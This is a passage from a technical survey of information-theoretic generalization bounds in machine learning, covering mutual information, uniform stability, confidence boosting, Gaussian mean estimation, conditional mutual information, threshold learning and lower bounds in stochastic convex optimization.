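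They also improve the inequalities for several other divergences, such as the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))². For the few-bit learner, the new Hellinger inequality bounds the failure probability at 5.9%, while the one by Esposito and colleagues bounds it at 6.0%. The true value is 2%. The improvement is larger when the distance is large. At a squared distance of 1, the old inequality gives no information, while the new one gives a bound of 75% for very rare events.

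For mutual information, nothing changes. Liu and colleagues list their KL inequality as equal to the best known one, and Issa and colleagues already had the same formula in 2019:

P(E) ≤ (D + ln(1 + (eᶜ − 1)·Q(E)))/c for any c > 0, with D in nats.

With the best c, this is their exact coin inequality, which is the best possible bound from D and Q(E) alone. The constructions in the previous section show that a proof specific to learning could improve on it by at most a constant factor, even though S and H have more structure than two arbitrary distributions. The 1/δ barrier for mutual information therefore remains.

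The 2026 paper also gives a bound for approximately private algorithms, with an additive term of order m·√(δ_DP/ε_DP). The older bound from *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* is of order δ_DP/ε_DP, which is far smaller when both bounds apply.

The factor of 1/m in the paper's bound on the average absolute gap must be a misprint. Older bounds have 1/√m there, and the faster 1/m rate would make the bound false for the learner that predicts the more common side of a coin, once it has seen more than about 110 tosses.

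### Uniform stability

The conditions so far limit what the output reveals, whereas uniform stability limits only how much the losses can change. A deterministic learner is uniformly stable with parameter γ if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the loss of its hypothesis on any example by at most γ.

For example, suppose the learner returns the average h of m numbers in [0,1], with loss |z − h|. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/m, so γ is at most 1/m. The learner could also encode its entire sample in the low-order digits of h with almost no effect on any loss, so it would have infinite mutual information and still be stable. However, the stability guarantee covers only this loss, and anyone who reads the encoded sample can construct a new hypothesis that overfits badly.

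Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, obtain a bound with a logarithmic dependence on δ. The expected gap is at most γ, since a training example differs from a fresh one only by a single replacement. Replacing one example changes the true error by at most γ and the training error by at most γ + 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that no single example can change by much, then gives

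L(H) − L_S(H) ≤ γ + (2γm + 1)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. If γ is of order 1/m, the gap is of order √(log(1/δ)/m), as for a fixed hypothesis.

Many useful learners are less stable than this. With a convex loss and a quadratic penalty of strength λ, γ is typically of order 1/(λm). Often λ is about 1/√m, so γ is also about 1/√m, and the bound exceeds 1 for any small δ.

Feldman and Vondrák improved it twice, in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), and *High Probability Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms with Nearly Optimal Rate* (2019). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020) removed another logarithm in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Up to constants, the bounds on the gap are:

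| Result | Bound | Order in m if γ = 1/√m and δ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(m·log(1/δ)) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √((γ + 1/m)·log(1/δ)) | 1/m^(1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·log m·log(m/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | (log m)²/√m |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | γ·log m·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/m) | (log m)/√m |

In all four bounds, δ appears only inside a logarithm, but the failure probability decays exponentially in m only if γ shrinks fast enough. For γ = 1/√m, the last bound gives a decay of roughly exp(−t√m/log m), up to a constant in the exponent. This is slower than exponential but faster than any power of m.

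The 1/√m term cannot be removed, because a learner that ignores its data has γ = 0 and still has a gap of that order. A term of order γ is also necessary because, if the data are continuous, a hypothesis with loss ½ − γ on its training examples and ½ everywhere else has a gap of γ on every sample.

It is less clear whether the factor log m·log(1/δ) is necessary. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy derive their generalization bound from an inequality for sums of weakly dependent variables, which they show is sharp up to a logarithmic factor. They show this for such sums in general, so a proof that uses more properties of the learner might still improve the generalization bound.

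The 1/√m term applies to the gap between training error and true error. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) show that bounds on how far the true error exceeds the best possible error can avoid this term if the losses satisfy an additional condition on their variance.

For a randomized learner, the stability condition has to hold for each fixed value of its random choices, because a learner that is stable on average can still have a large gap on an individual run. For the learner that releases a fraction t of its sample with probability q, replacing one example changes any loss by at most tq on average over its random choices. The gap averaged over those choices is tq on every sample, but on an individual run it is t with probability q. The few-bit learner is deterministic and fails the condition, since replacing one example can change the loss on half of the domain from 0 to 1.

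### Confidence boosting

If a learner usually does well but fails too often, a user can run it several times on separate data and keep the best result. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues describe this method in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (1991).

Let the excess error be the amount by which the true error of a hypothesis exceeds the best in its class. Suppose that k examples are enough for an average excess error of t/4. For a learner that returns hypotheses from the class, the excess is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most t/2 with probability at least ½. The user then proceeds as follows:

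1. Split off r = log₂(2/δ) separate parts of k examples, rounding r up, and train on each part.
2. Test the r hypotheses on 8·ln(4r/δ)/t² further examples.
3. Return the hypothesis with the lowest error on this validation set.

The probability that all r hypotheses are bad is at most 2⁻ʳ, which is at most δ/2. The probability that any validation error differs from the true error by more than t/4 is also at most δ/2. If neither happens, the chosen hypothesis has an excess error of at most t. The number of examples grows only with log(1/δ), apart from a much smaller log r term.

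For the few-bit learner, four parts of 100 examples and a validation set of 30 reduce the failure probability to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Nearly all of this is the probability that all four hypotheses are wrong, which is 0.02⁴. If at least one is correct, a wrong one can be selected only if it makes no mistakes on the validation set, which has probability 2⁻³⁰ for each wrong hypothesis. If the original learner used all 430 examples at once, with a list of subsets made for that sample size, it would fail with probability about 0.5%.

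Boosting changes the algorithm, so the original learner still fails as often as before and remains a counterexample to any exponential bound in terms of the mutual information I. Boosting also controls only the true error, and does not guarantee a small gap on each run when the average signed gap is small.

The validation step assumes that the user compares a fixed set of r hypotheses once. If the user trains new hypotheses after seeing the results and tests them on the same examples, they can overfit the validation set too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives an algorithm for this case, Thresholdout. If a hypothesis performs about equally well on the training and validation sets, Thresholdout only confirms this, which reveals very little about the validation set. Otherwise it returns a noisy estimate of the hypothesis's performance on the validation set. It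 can check a number of hypotheses exponential in the size of the validation set, provided that the number that overfit grows at most quadratically with that size.

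## Estimating a Gaussian mean: problems where the gap falls faster than 1/√m

The learner that predicts the more common side of a coin has an expected gap of order 1/√m, so no faster rate holds for all learners. Many learners have a smaller gap, but the standard bounds do not show it. The usual test case is a simple learner that estimates the mean of a Gaussian distribution.

### The sample mean under squared loss

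The examples are numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The learner returns their average H, and the loss on an example z is (H − z)².

A fresh example has variance σ² around μ, and H has variance σ²/m, so the expected true error is σ²(1 + 1/m). The expected training error is σ²(1 − 1/m), which is smaller because H is the number that best fits the training examples. The expected gap therefore has size 2σ²/m. With σ = 1 and m = 100, the expected errors are 1.01 and 0.99, and the gap is 0.02.

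The whole-sample bound is vacuous here because the sample determines H exactly and H has a continuous distribution, which makes I(S;H) infinite. The bound also requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian with the same parameter for every hypothesis, but the variance of (h − Z)² grows without limit as h moves away from μ.

Bu and colleagues avoid both problems by using the information about one example at a time. Z_i and H have correlation 1/√m, and two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ln(1 − ρ²) nats. Hence

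I(Z_i;H) = ½ln(m/(m − 1)) ≈ 1/(2m),

which adds up to only about half a nat over the whole sample. Their bound also needs a condition on the loss only for an independent pair H and Z, instead of for every h separately. The result is

|G| ≤ σ²(1 + 1/m)·√(2 ln(m/(m − 1))) ≈ σ²√(2/m),

where G is the expected gap. This is finite but falls only as 1/√m. It is seven times the true gap at m = 100 and 71 times at m = 10,000.

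Another of their examples uses a different loss on standard Gaussian points in the plane. A hypothesis is a direction, and the loss is minus the point's component in that direction. The learner picks the direction of the sample mean. The expected gap is √(π/(2m)), or 0.125 at m = 100, and for large m the individual-sample bound is almost exact. The mutual information between each point and the output is about π/(4m) nats, or 0.0079 nats at m = 100, compared with 0.0050 when the output is the sample mean itself. The amounts of information are similar, but the gap here is six times as large, so the difference must come from the loss.

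### Variation that all hypotheses share

For a sub-Gaussian loss, the individual-sample bound multiplies the scale of the loss by √(2·I(Z_i;H)). The information falls as 1/m, so if the scale stays fixed, the bound falls as 1/√m. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, show that the fixed scale is what goes wrong. The squared loss is a sum of two parts:

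(h − z)² = (μ − z)² + r(h, z).

The first part is the loss of the best hypothesis, μ. It doesn't depend on h, so its average is the same on training examples as on fresh ones, and it contributes nothing to the expected gap. But it accounts for almost all of the variation in the loss. The second part, the excess loss, equals (h − μ)² − 2(h − μ)(z − μ), and it shrinks as H approaches μ. At m = 100, with H and Z independent, the standard deviation is 1.43 for the loss and 0.20 for the excess loss.

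Wu and colleagues keep the formula and apply the sub-Gaussian assumption to r, with parameter σ²√(8/m). The bound becomes

|G| ≤ σ²√((8/m)·ln(m/(m − 1))) ≈ 2.83σ²/m,

which has the right rate. (The tails of r are heavier than Gaussian, but the proof needs the inequality only at one value of λ, where it holds.)

The shared part still affects the gap on any single sample. The learner's gap has standard deviation σ²√(2/m), or 0.14 at m = 100, because the training error of even a fixed hypothesis fluctuates by about that much. The faster rate therefore applies to the average signed gap, but not to the size of the gap on a typical run. It also applies to the excess error, the amount by which the true error of H exceeds that of μ, which averages σ²/m.

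### An exact bound for one problem

Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023), in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, remove the remaining constant. They fix one training example z and consider F = L(h) − (h − z)² as a function of h. The h² terms cancel, so F is linear in h.

For equality in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, λF has to match the log-ratio of the two distributions. Given z, H is Gaussian with variance σ²(m − 1)/m². The log-ratio of two Gaussian densities is linear only if they have the same variance, and the overall distribution of H has the slightly larger variance σ²/m. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare H with a Gaussian reference distribution that has mean μ and the smaller variance. Averaged over z, the KL divergence is 1/(2(m − 1)) and the exponential term is 2λ²σ⁴(m − 1)/m². The bound is the minimum over λ > 0 of

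[1/(2(m − 1)) + 2λ²σ⁴(m − 1)/m²]/λ,

which is 2σ²/m, exactly the true gap for every m ≥ 2.

Using the overall distribution of H as the reference costs very little. The divergence is then I(Z_i;H), and the bound is (2σ²/m)·√(m·ln(m/(m − 1))), or 0.02005 at m = 100. (The paper prints m − 1 instead of m under the root, which would put the bound slightly below the true gap.)

Fixing z first matters much more. If we average over z inside the exponential term, F again includes the fluctuation of (z − μ)², and the bound at m = 100 is 0.137. Zhou and colleagues call this version asymptotically optimal too, but it is of order 1/√m.

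For σ = 1, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound on the expected gap | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True size | 0.0200 | 0.000200 |
| Bu and colleagues, fixed scale | 0.143 | 0.0141 |
| Wu and colleagues, sub-Gaussian excess loss | 0.0284 | 0.000283 |
| Zhou and colleagues, overall distribution of H | 0.02005 | 0.000200 |
| Zhou and colleagues, adjusted reference distribution | 0.0200 | 0.000200 |

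The exact bound also covers weighted averages with added Gaussian noise, which have the same gap as long as the weights add up to one. In several dimensions, applying the bound directly gives the exact gap only in special cases. For two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 100, it gives 283/m, while the true gap is 202/m. Splitting the loss by coordinate and bounding each part separately gives the exact gap again.

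The claim that the bound is exactly tight covers one family of problems. Evaluating the bound requires μ and σ², and anyone who knows σ² can compute the gap without the bound. The result is useful as a test of the proof method because it shows that information-based bounds need not be loose on this problem, as earlier ones were.

### A condition on the excess loss

To go beyond the Gaussian problem, Wu and colleagues assume that for some constants η > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1,

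ln E[e^(−ηr)] ≤ −cη·E[r],

where H and Z are independent and E[r] is positive. They call this the (η, c)-central condition. Putting −ηr into the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

I(Z_i;H) ≥ −η·E[r(H, Z_i)] + cη·E[r(H, Z)].

After averaging over the training examples and rearranging, the expected true error exceeds the expected training error by at most

((1 − c)/c)·R + (1/(cηm))·Σᵢ I(Z_i;H).

R is the average excess loss on the training examples. It is never positive for a learner that minimizes training error, so the first term never increases the bound. The second term has no square root and falls as 1/m if the individual information terms sum to a constant. For the Gaussian mean, η = 1/(8σ²) and c = ½ give a bound of about 7σ²/m, which has the right rate but a loose constant.

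An older requirement, the Bernstein condition, is easier to interpret. In its strongest form, it requires that E[r²] ≤ B·E[r] for some constant B. A hypothesis whose true error is close to the best possible must then have nearly the same loss as the best one on most examples. If r is never below −b, this implies the central condition with c = ½ and η equal to the smaller of 1/b and 1/(2B(e − 2)). The Gaussian excess loss satisfies the Bernstein condition, with E[r²] ≈ 4σ²·E[r], but it has no lower bound, so Wu and colleagues check the central condition directly.

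The two coin hypotheses violate the condition when the coin is fair. Both have a true error of ½, so E[r] = 0, but their losses differ on every toss. No value of B therefore satisfies it, and the gap is of order 1/√m. The directions in the plane also violate the condition because they all have the same true error.

If the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the learner picks the worse hypothesis, r is either +1 or −1 and averages 0.2, so B = 5 is enough. At m = 101, the new bound is at most 0.014, the square-root bound is 0.022, and the true gap is 0.005.

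The 1/√m rate is therefore the best possible for learners in general, but 1/m is possible when the excess loss meets such a condition and the sum of the individual informations is bounded. Wu and colleagues also give a weaker condition that leads to rates between 1/√m and 1/m.

### Zero training error

The central condition can also apply to the loss itself instead of the excess loss. This doesn't give a useful bound in the Gaussian problem, because R becomes the training error, which stays near σ² even as m grows. But that term vanishes for a learner with zero training error.

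Every loss between 0 and 1 with a positive average satisfies the condition with cη = 1 − e^(−η), whatever the value of η. Letting η grow gives

E[L(H)] ≤ (1/m)·Σᵢ I(Z_i;H) ≤ I(S;H)/m.

The few-bit learner from the section on learnability comes close to this bound. At m = 100, its expected true error is 1.0% and the bound is 1.4%. Its error falls as 1/m while its information stays bounded, so 1/m is the right rate for learners with zero training error.

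Estimating a coin's heads probability to a given accuracy takes fewer tosses if the coin never lands heads. For a nearly fair coin, it takes about 9,600 tosses to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, because the observed fraction of heads has a standard deviation of about ½/√m after m tosses. But if a coin lands tails 300 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that its heads probability is below 0.01, because a coin with a heads probability of 0.01 or more would have less than a 5% chance of producing that run. If we replace 0.01 with a tolerance t, the first task takes on the order of 1/t² tosses and the second takes on the order of 1/t.

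The same difference explains why the bound in Theorem 8 of Bassily and colleagues improves from order I/(mt²) to I/(mt) when the training error is zero. With I = 10 bits, t = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the required number of examples falls from about 5.5 million to about 76,000. The improvement applies to single runs as well as to the average gap because a training error that is always zero cannot fluctuate.

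When the training error is small but nonzero, the bound on the gap lies between the bound for zero training error and the square-root bound. Let p be the expected training error, q the expected true error, and d(p‖q) the KL divergence between coin flips with heads probabilities p and q. For losses in [0,1], the Donsker–Varadhan argument gives d(p‖q) ≤ I(S;H)/m. If I(S;H)/m is 0.01 nats, the gap is at most 0.010 for p = 0, 0.037 for p = 5% and 0.070 for p = 50%. The square-root bound is 0.071 in all three cases.

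### Exact formulas for every learner

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is finite for the Gaussian mean, but it takes its maximum value, m·ln 2 nats, because the average of m real numbers almost surely identifies which member of each candidate pair the learner trained on. Dividing by m therefore leaves a constant. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2020), in *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error*, noticed this weakness and proposed conditioning on one pair at a time. The resulting bound is better, but it still falls only as 1/√m for this problem.

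Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, use much less information. They take the loss on just one member of a pair and ask what it reveals about whether the learner trained on that member. Suppose that the loss is 0 or 1 and that the learner ignores the order of its examples. The loss is then 1 with probability p if the learner trained on the candidate and with probability q if it did not. Each case has probability ½, so the mutual information is

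½·d(p‖(p + q)/2) + ½·d(q‖(p + q)/2).

This is the binary Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. For a fixed p, it increases as q rises above p, so p and the information together determine q when q is at least p. For other losses in [0,1], Dong and colleagues randomly round each loss to 0 or 1 while preserving its average, and the equality still holds.

This kind of exactness holds for nearly every learner and distribution, but only because the information is the gap in another form. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the information is 0.0067 nats, and someone who knows 0.2 and 0.0067 can recover 0.3. But calculating the information requires q, and estimating it from data requires losses on examples outside the training sample, whose average is already an estimate of q. The formula therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues, which limits only bounds computable from the sample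 and the hypothesis. The formula could still lead to a useful bound if a separate argument gave an upper bound on the information.

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* extends this setting to m training examples and any number of unused candidates. One unused candidate gives leave-one-out CMI, and if the set of hypotheses is finite, the limit as the number of unused candidates goes to infinity is ordinary mutual information.

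The paper tests the bounds on a coin version of the Gaussian problem, where the learner returns the fraction of heads and the loss is squared error. For a fair coin and m = 100, the expected gap has size 0.005, the individual-sample bound is about 0.05, and the leave-one-out bound is about 0.59. The leave-one-out bound hardly improves with more data, because anyone who knows all 101 tosses and the fraction of heads among the 100 used can work out how the unused toss landed.

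For 0–1 losses and learners that ignore the order of their examples, the 2026 paper also has an exact formula for each number of unused candidates. Each formula uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence that weights p and q by the shares of used and unused candidates. The paper gives the information as an explicit function of p and q, so here too, calculating it requires knowing the gap. All these formulas give the same true error, so a researcher can choose whichever is easiest to analyse.

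For small gaps, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is proportional to the square of the gap. With about a hundred tosses, the loss on one candidate carries 0.000017 nats of information for the learner that returns the fraction of heads and 0.0008 nats for the one that predicts the more common side. With a hundred times as many tosses, the first number would be 10,000 times smaller and the second only 100 times smaller. The exact formula therefore gives a gap of order 1/m for the first learner and 1/√m for the second. It needs no separate condition on the loss, but it still requires a proof of how fast the information falls.

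## Thresholds and convex optimization: accurate learners that must reveal much information

The bound √(I(S;H)/(2m)) on the expected gap falls as 1/√m only if I(S;H) stays bounded as m grows. A learner that reveals m/2 bits, or half a bit per example, has a bound of 0.42 at every sample size. Not every learning problem has an accurate learner that reveals little. In two standard problems, finding a threshold on a line and minimizing a convex loss in many dimensions, accurate learners must reveal a lot about their data on at least some distributions.

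### Thresholds on N points

Let the domain be the integers from 1 to N, where N is a power of two. The threshold at k assigns the label 1 to every integer from k upwards. Bassily and colleagues consider learners that always return a threshold with zero training error. They prove that for every such learner there is a distribution on which I(S;H) is at least of order (log log N)/m².

Suppose first that the learner is deterministic. We give it a sample with m − 2 copies of the number 1 labeled 0, then a number i labeled 0, then a larger number j labeled 1. The learner's threshold must be above i and no higher than j. We write this threshold in cells (i, j) and (j, i) of an N × N table, and write i in each diagonal cell (i, i). Every cell then contains a number between its row and column numbers, inclusive.

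Any symmetric table like this has a row with at least log₂N + 1 different numbers. For N = 2, the rows are (1, x) and (x, 2), where x is 1 or 2, so one of them contains both numbers. To go from N to 2N, we divide the larger table into quarters. The top-left quarter contains only numbers up to N and has a row r with at least log₂N + 1 different numbers. The bottom-right quarter contains only numbers above N and has a column c with at least as many. If the number where row r crosses column c is at most N, it is new to column c; otherwise it is new to row r. So some row or column of the larger table has at least log₂N + 2 = log₂(2N) + 1 different numbers. If it is a column, the matching row contains the same numbers because the table is symmetric.

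At least about half of the different numbers in this row are on the same side of the diagonal. Suppose they are on the right. Then the learner returns a different threshold for each of about ½·log₂N numbers k when the sample has r labeled 0 and k labeled 1. Bassily and colleagues choose a distribution that gives r a probability of 1/(2(m − 2)), spreads the same probability evenly over these k, and puts the rest on the number 1. With probability of order 1/m², the sample consists of m − 2 ones, then r, then one of these k. The threshold then identifies k, which takes log₂(½·log₂N) bits. Multiplying this number of bits by the sample's probability gives the lower bound. For a randomized learner, each cell contains a probability distribution over thresholds. The same induction gives a row with log₂N + 1 distributions and disjoint sets of thresholds, one for each distribution, such that each distribution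 puts at least half of its probability on its own set.

The factor 1/m² appears only because the proof counts one order of the examples. If a deterministic learner ignores their order, the proof can count all m(m − 1) positions of r and k, and such samples have a probability of about 9% for large m. The lower bound is then of order log log N for every m.

In practice this is a small amount. With N = 2⁶⁴, the lower bound for such a learner is about half a bit. Bassily and colleagues also show that a learner that picks a consistent threshold uniformly at random reveals at most log₂log₂N + 1 bits, or 7 bits here. With 1,000 examples, the bound I(S;H)/m for learners with zero training error then limits the expected true error to 0.5%. The problem is serious only for an infinite domain such as the real line. There the lower bound is infinite, so no bound in terms of I(S;H) can cover every distribution,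 even though the VC dimension is 1.

VC dimension alone does not cause this. The functions that equal 1 at a single point have VC dimension 1, as thresholds do, but choosing a consistent one at random reveals at most 2 bits when m is at most N/2. The learner's ignorance of the distribution also matters. For any class of VC dimension d, Bassily and colleagues construct a consistent learner that knows the distribution of the points in advance, but not their labels, and reveals only order d·log m bits, whatever the size of the domain.

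Their lower bound leaves open whether a learner could reveal less by sometimes making training errors or by returning a function that is not a threshold. According to *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023), Livni and Moran ruled this out in 2020 by showing that any learner of thresholds must reveal an unbounded amount of information.

### Conditional mutual information

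*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) defines CMI using m pairs of candidate examples, where a fair coin toss decides which candidate in each pair goes into the training sample. CMI is the mutual information between the learner's output and the m coin tosses, given all 2m candidates. Since m fair coin tosses contain m bits of information, CMI is at most m bits, even for real-valued data.

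For the 0–1 loss, every class of VC dimension d has a learner that minimizes the training error and has a CMI of at most d·ln m + 2 nats. The learner goes through the hypotheses in a fixed order and returns the first one with the lowest training error. If it returns h, it would return h again if we relabeled all 2m candidates according to h and trained it on all of them. So, given the candidates, the learner has at most as many possible outputs as the class has ways to label 2m points. There are at most e²·mᵈ such labelings, and the logarithm of e²·mᵈ is the bound on CMI. The resulting bound on the expected gap, √(2·CMI/m), is of order √(d·log m/m), which is the VC rate except for the logarithm. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjecture that a learner that only approximately minimizes the training error can avoid the logarithm.

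When some threshold fits the data perfectly, a learner that puts its threshold at the smallest training example with label 1 has a CMI of at most 2 bits for every m. Given the candidates, the smallest one with label 1 is in the training sample with probability ½. If it is not, the next one is usually in the sample with probability ½, and so on. This is like tossing a coin until the first heads, and the number of tosses has an entropy of 2 bits. At 1,000 examples, the bound on the expected gap is 0.05, compared with 0.13 from the general result. For continuous data, the same learner has infinite mutual information.

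These results guarantee only that some learner has a small CMI. A consistent threshold learner that encoded its sample in the low-order digits of its output would have a CMI close to m bits, but it would classify new points just as well.

### Convex optimization in many dimensions

In stochastic convex optimization, a hypothesis is a vector w of n real numbers with length at most 1. The loss on each example is convex in w and changes by at most a constant times the distance w moves. Logistic regression with bounded data is one such problem. We write ε for the excess error of w over the best hypothesis.

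About 1/ε² examples are enough for stochastic gradient descent, or for minimizing the training error plus a quadratic penalty, no matter how large n is. But some other learners that minimize the training error overfit unless m is at least of order n. So uniform bounds, which treat all hypotheses alike, cannot explain why the first two methods work. Livni chose this problem to test information bounds because they depend on the algorithm and so might succeed where uniform bounds fail.

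Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2023) gave the first negative results, which concern gradient descent. With a suitable step size, gradient descent learns these convex problems from an optimal number of examples. But they construct a problem in 2m² dimensions where the information-based bounds for gradient descent, including those that use CMI, do not go to zero as m grows. This left open whether another algorithm could be as accurate and reveal less information.

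Livni's theorem covers every algorithm. In the construction, each coordinate of an example z is +1/√n or −1/√n, so z has length 1, and the loss is ‖w − z‖². The best hypothesis is the mean of the distribution, so learning amounts to estimating the biases of n coins. The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, a tool developed to attack private algorithms. Suppose a coin's bias is random and the learner estimates it from m tosses. An estimate that ignores the tosses cannot be accurate for most biases, so an accurate estimate must be correlated with the tosses, and the lemma gives a lower limit on this correlation. Livni converts this into a lower limit on the information that the estimate reveals about the tosses. Because the coins are independent, the information adds up over the n coordinates.

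For any ε below 1/54, a learner with average excess error ε must reveal at least order n/(ε⁵m⁶) bits on some distribution, up to logarithms. At the usual accuracy of ε ≈ 1/√m, this is n/m^3.5, so the mutual-information bound is vacuous once n is much larger than m^4.5. Livni's discussion gives n/m^2.5 instead of n/m^3.5, which does not match the theorem as stated.

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) point out that this does not show that the learner memorizes many examples. Each example has n coordinates, so copying a single one could account for all the information. That copy would contribute only one bit to the CMI. Livni therefore asked whether an optimal learner could have a CMI that grows more slowly than √m.

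Attias and colleagues show that it cannot, using examples from the same cube and the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩, where ⟨w, z⟩ is the inner product. Suppose that, on every distribution, a learner has excess error at most ε with probability at least 1 − ε, and that n is at least of order m²·log m. Then its CMI is at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution. Learning to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so a learner that uses only that many must reveal a constant fraction of the maximum m bits. The standard CMI bound then stays above a constant, however small ε is. For losses that curve upwards at least as fast as a fixed quadratic, about 1/ε examples are enough and the CMI is at least of order 1/ε, so the bound again stays above a constant for a learner that uses only that many.

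A learner with more data than it needs can reveal less information by training on a random subset of about 1/ε² examples. Its CMI is then at most of order 1/ε², which matches the lower bound. The CMI bound on the generalization gap is of order 1/(ε√m), so it falls to ε only when m reaches 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, m must be 10,000 for the bound to reach ε, even though 100 examples are enough to learn the problem.

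Measuring CMI one pair at a time does not help here, although it often gives tighter bounds. Attias and colleagues prove the same lower bounds for this version of CMI, but in the general case their proof covers only learners that return a vector in the unit ball.

They also construct an adversary that uses this information to decide, given the learner's output and a point, whether the point was in the training sample. It can recognize on the order of 1/ε² training points, while the probability that it mistakes any of m fresh points for a training point is as small as desired. For an optimal learner, the recognized points make up a constant fraction of the training sample. Therefore, unlike some learners for classes of finite VC dimension, no optimal learner for this problem can base its output on a small, fixed number of its examples.

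*On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych et al., 2025) weakens the assumptions. It again uses a linear loss, but with parameters in a cube and examples that are mostly zeros. If a learner's average excess error is of order 1/√m, an adversary who knows the population mean can recognize order m training points. The dimension only needs to be of order m, times a logarithm that depends on the allowed rate of false accusations.

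Such an attack needs many points to be correlated with the output, and a large total correlation does not guarantee this, since a few points could account for all of it. But if m scores sum to order m and their squares sum to at most order m, then a constant fraction of the scores must be at least some positive constant. Voitovych and colleagues prove bounds on sums of squares for this kind of argument. For example, when the parameter set is a polytope with V vertices, the square root of the sum of squares is at most of order √m + √(log V) with high probability.

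All of these lower bounds require the learner to be accurate on many distributions. A learner that always returns the best hypothesis for one distribution is perfectly accurate on that distribution and reveals nothing about its training sample.

### What the sample mean reveals

The generalization gap depends only on losses, so an observer who sees all of w has far more information than is needed to bound it. Wang and Mao (2023) therefore proposed a smaller measure, loss-difference CMI, in which the observer sees only the difference between the two losses for each pair of candidates. This processing of the output can only remove information, so the lower bounds above might no longer apply. Yueksel's *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* shows that loss-difference CMI is still of order m bits for a wide range of losses.

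The sample mean is a simple example. Let all the coordinates of z be fair, so the population mean is zero, and let the loss be ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩, which is equivalent to Livni's. The learner that minimizes the training error returns the sample mean z̄. Its average excess error is 1/(2m), and its expected gap has size 1/m.

The term ½‖w‖² is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels, leaving the difference between ⟨z̄, z⟩ for the training example and for the unused candidate. The training example has weight 1/m in the mean z̄, and its inner product with itself is 1, so its ⟨z̄, z⟩ is 1/m on average, compared with 0 for the unused candidate. Both values also contain noise from inner products with the other examples. These inner products are about 1/√n each, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Together they give the difference a standard deviation of about √(2/(mn)).

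So each difference is a signal of size 1/m, whose sign shows which candidate the learner trained on, plus noise that shrinks as n grows. For m = 100 the signal is 0.01:

| Coordinates n | Standard deviation of the noise | Information per pair (bits) | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 6,400 | 0.0018 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The last column gives Wang and Mao's bound, which averages √(2·information) over the pairs, with the information in nats, and multiplies the average by the length of the range of the losses, which is 2 here. The true gap is 0.01 in every row. In the last row the signal is more than five times the noise, so guessing from the sign alone would be wrong on fewer than one pair in a hundred million.

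The gap in this problem is easy to bound without information theory. The gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the population mean and the sample mean. Since w has length at most 1, the gap is at most the length of that difference, which averages at most 1/√m. This bound holds for every learner and every n.

Yueksel proves that, like the sample mean, other accurate learners reveal much information. The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, with or without a suitable penalty on large w. It assumes that the dimension n is at least of order m and that the learner, using the optimal number of examples for ε, has an average excess error of at most ε on every distribution with independent coordinates. The loss differences then reveal order m bits on some distribution. Bounds that use this information with the full range of the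 losses therefore stay above a constant on that distribution, although every learner's expected gap is at most 4L/√m, where L limits the slope of the loss. Yueksel also wrote the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

In simulations with slightly biased coordinates and n = 64m, the sample mean's loss differences contained about 0.9 bits per pair for every m from 50 to 3,000. Wang and Mao's bounds did not fall as m increased, and their ratio to the true gap rose from 128 to 6,290.

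Yueksel traces the failure to the range of the losses. The differences could be as large as 2, but in the last row of the table their root-mean-square size is only 0.0102. Using this size instead of the range gives a bound of 0.012 on a gap of 0.010. However, the root-mean-square size is itself an upper bound on the gap and is slightly tighter than 0.012, so using the information does not improve the bound.

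The theorem also covers an observer who sees the loss differences with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. The information is then of order m/(1 + (τ/ε)²) bits in the worst case. Noise much smaller than the excess error ε barely changes the information, while noise ten times the excess error reduces it by a factor of about a hundred, ignoring constants.

The requirement on n is nearly necessary. If n is much smaller than m/log m, a learner can round its output to a grid fine enough to keep the excess error below 2ε, and the grid has too few points to encode m bits.

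### Projecting and rounding the output

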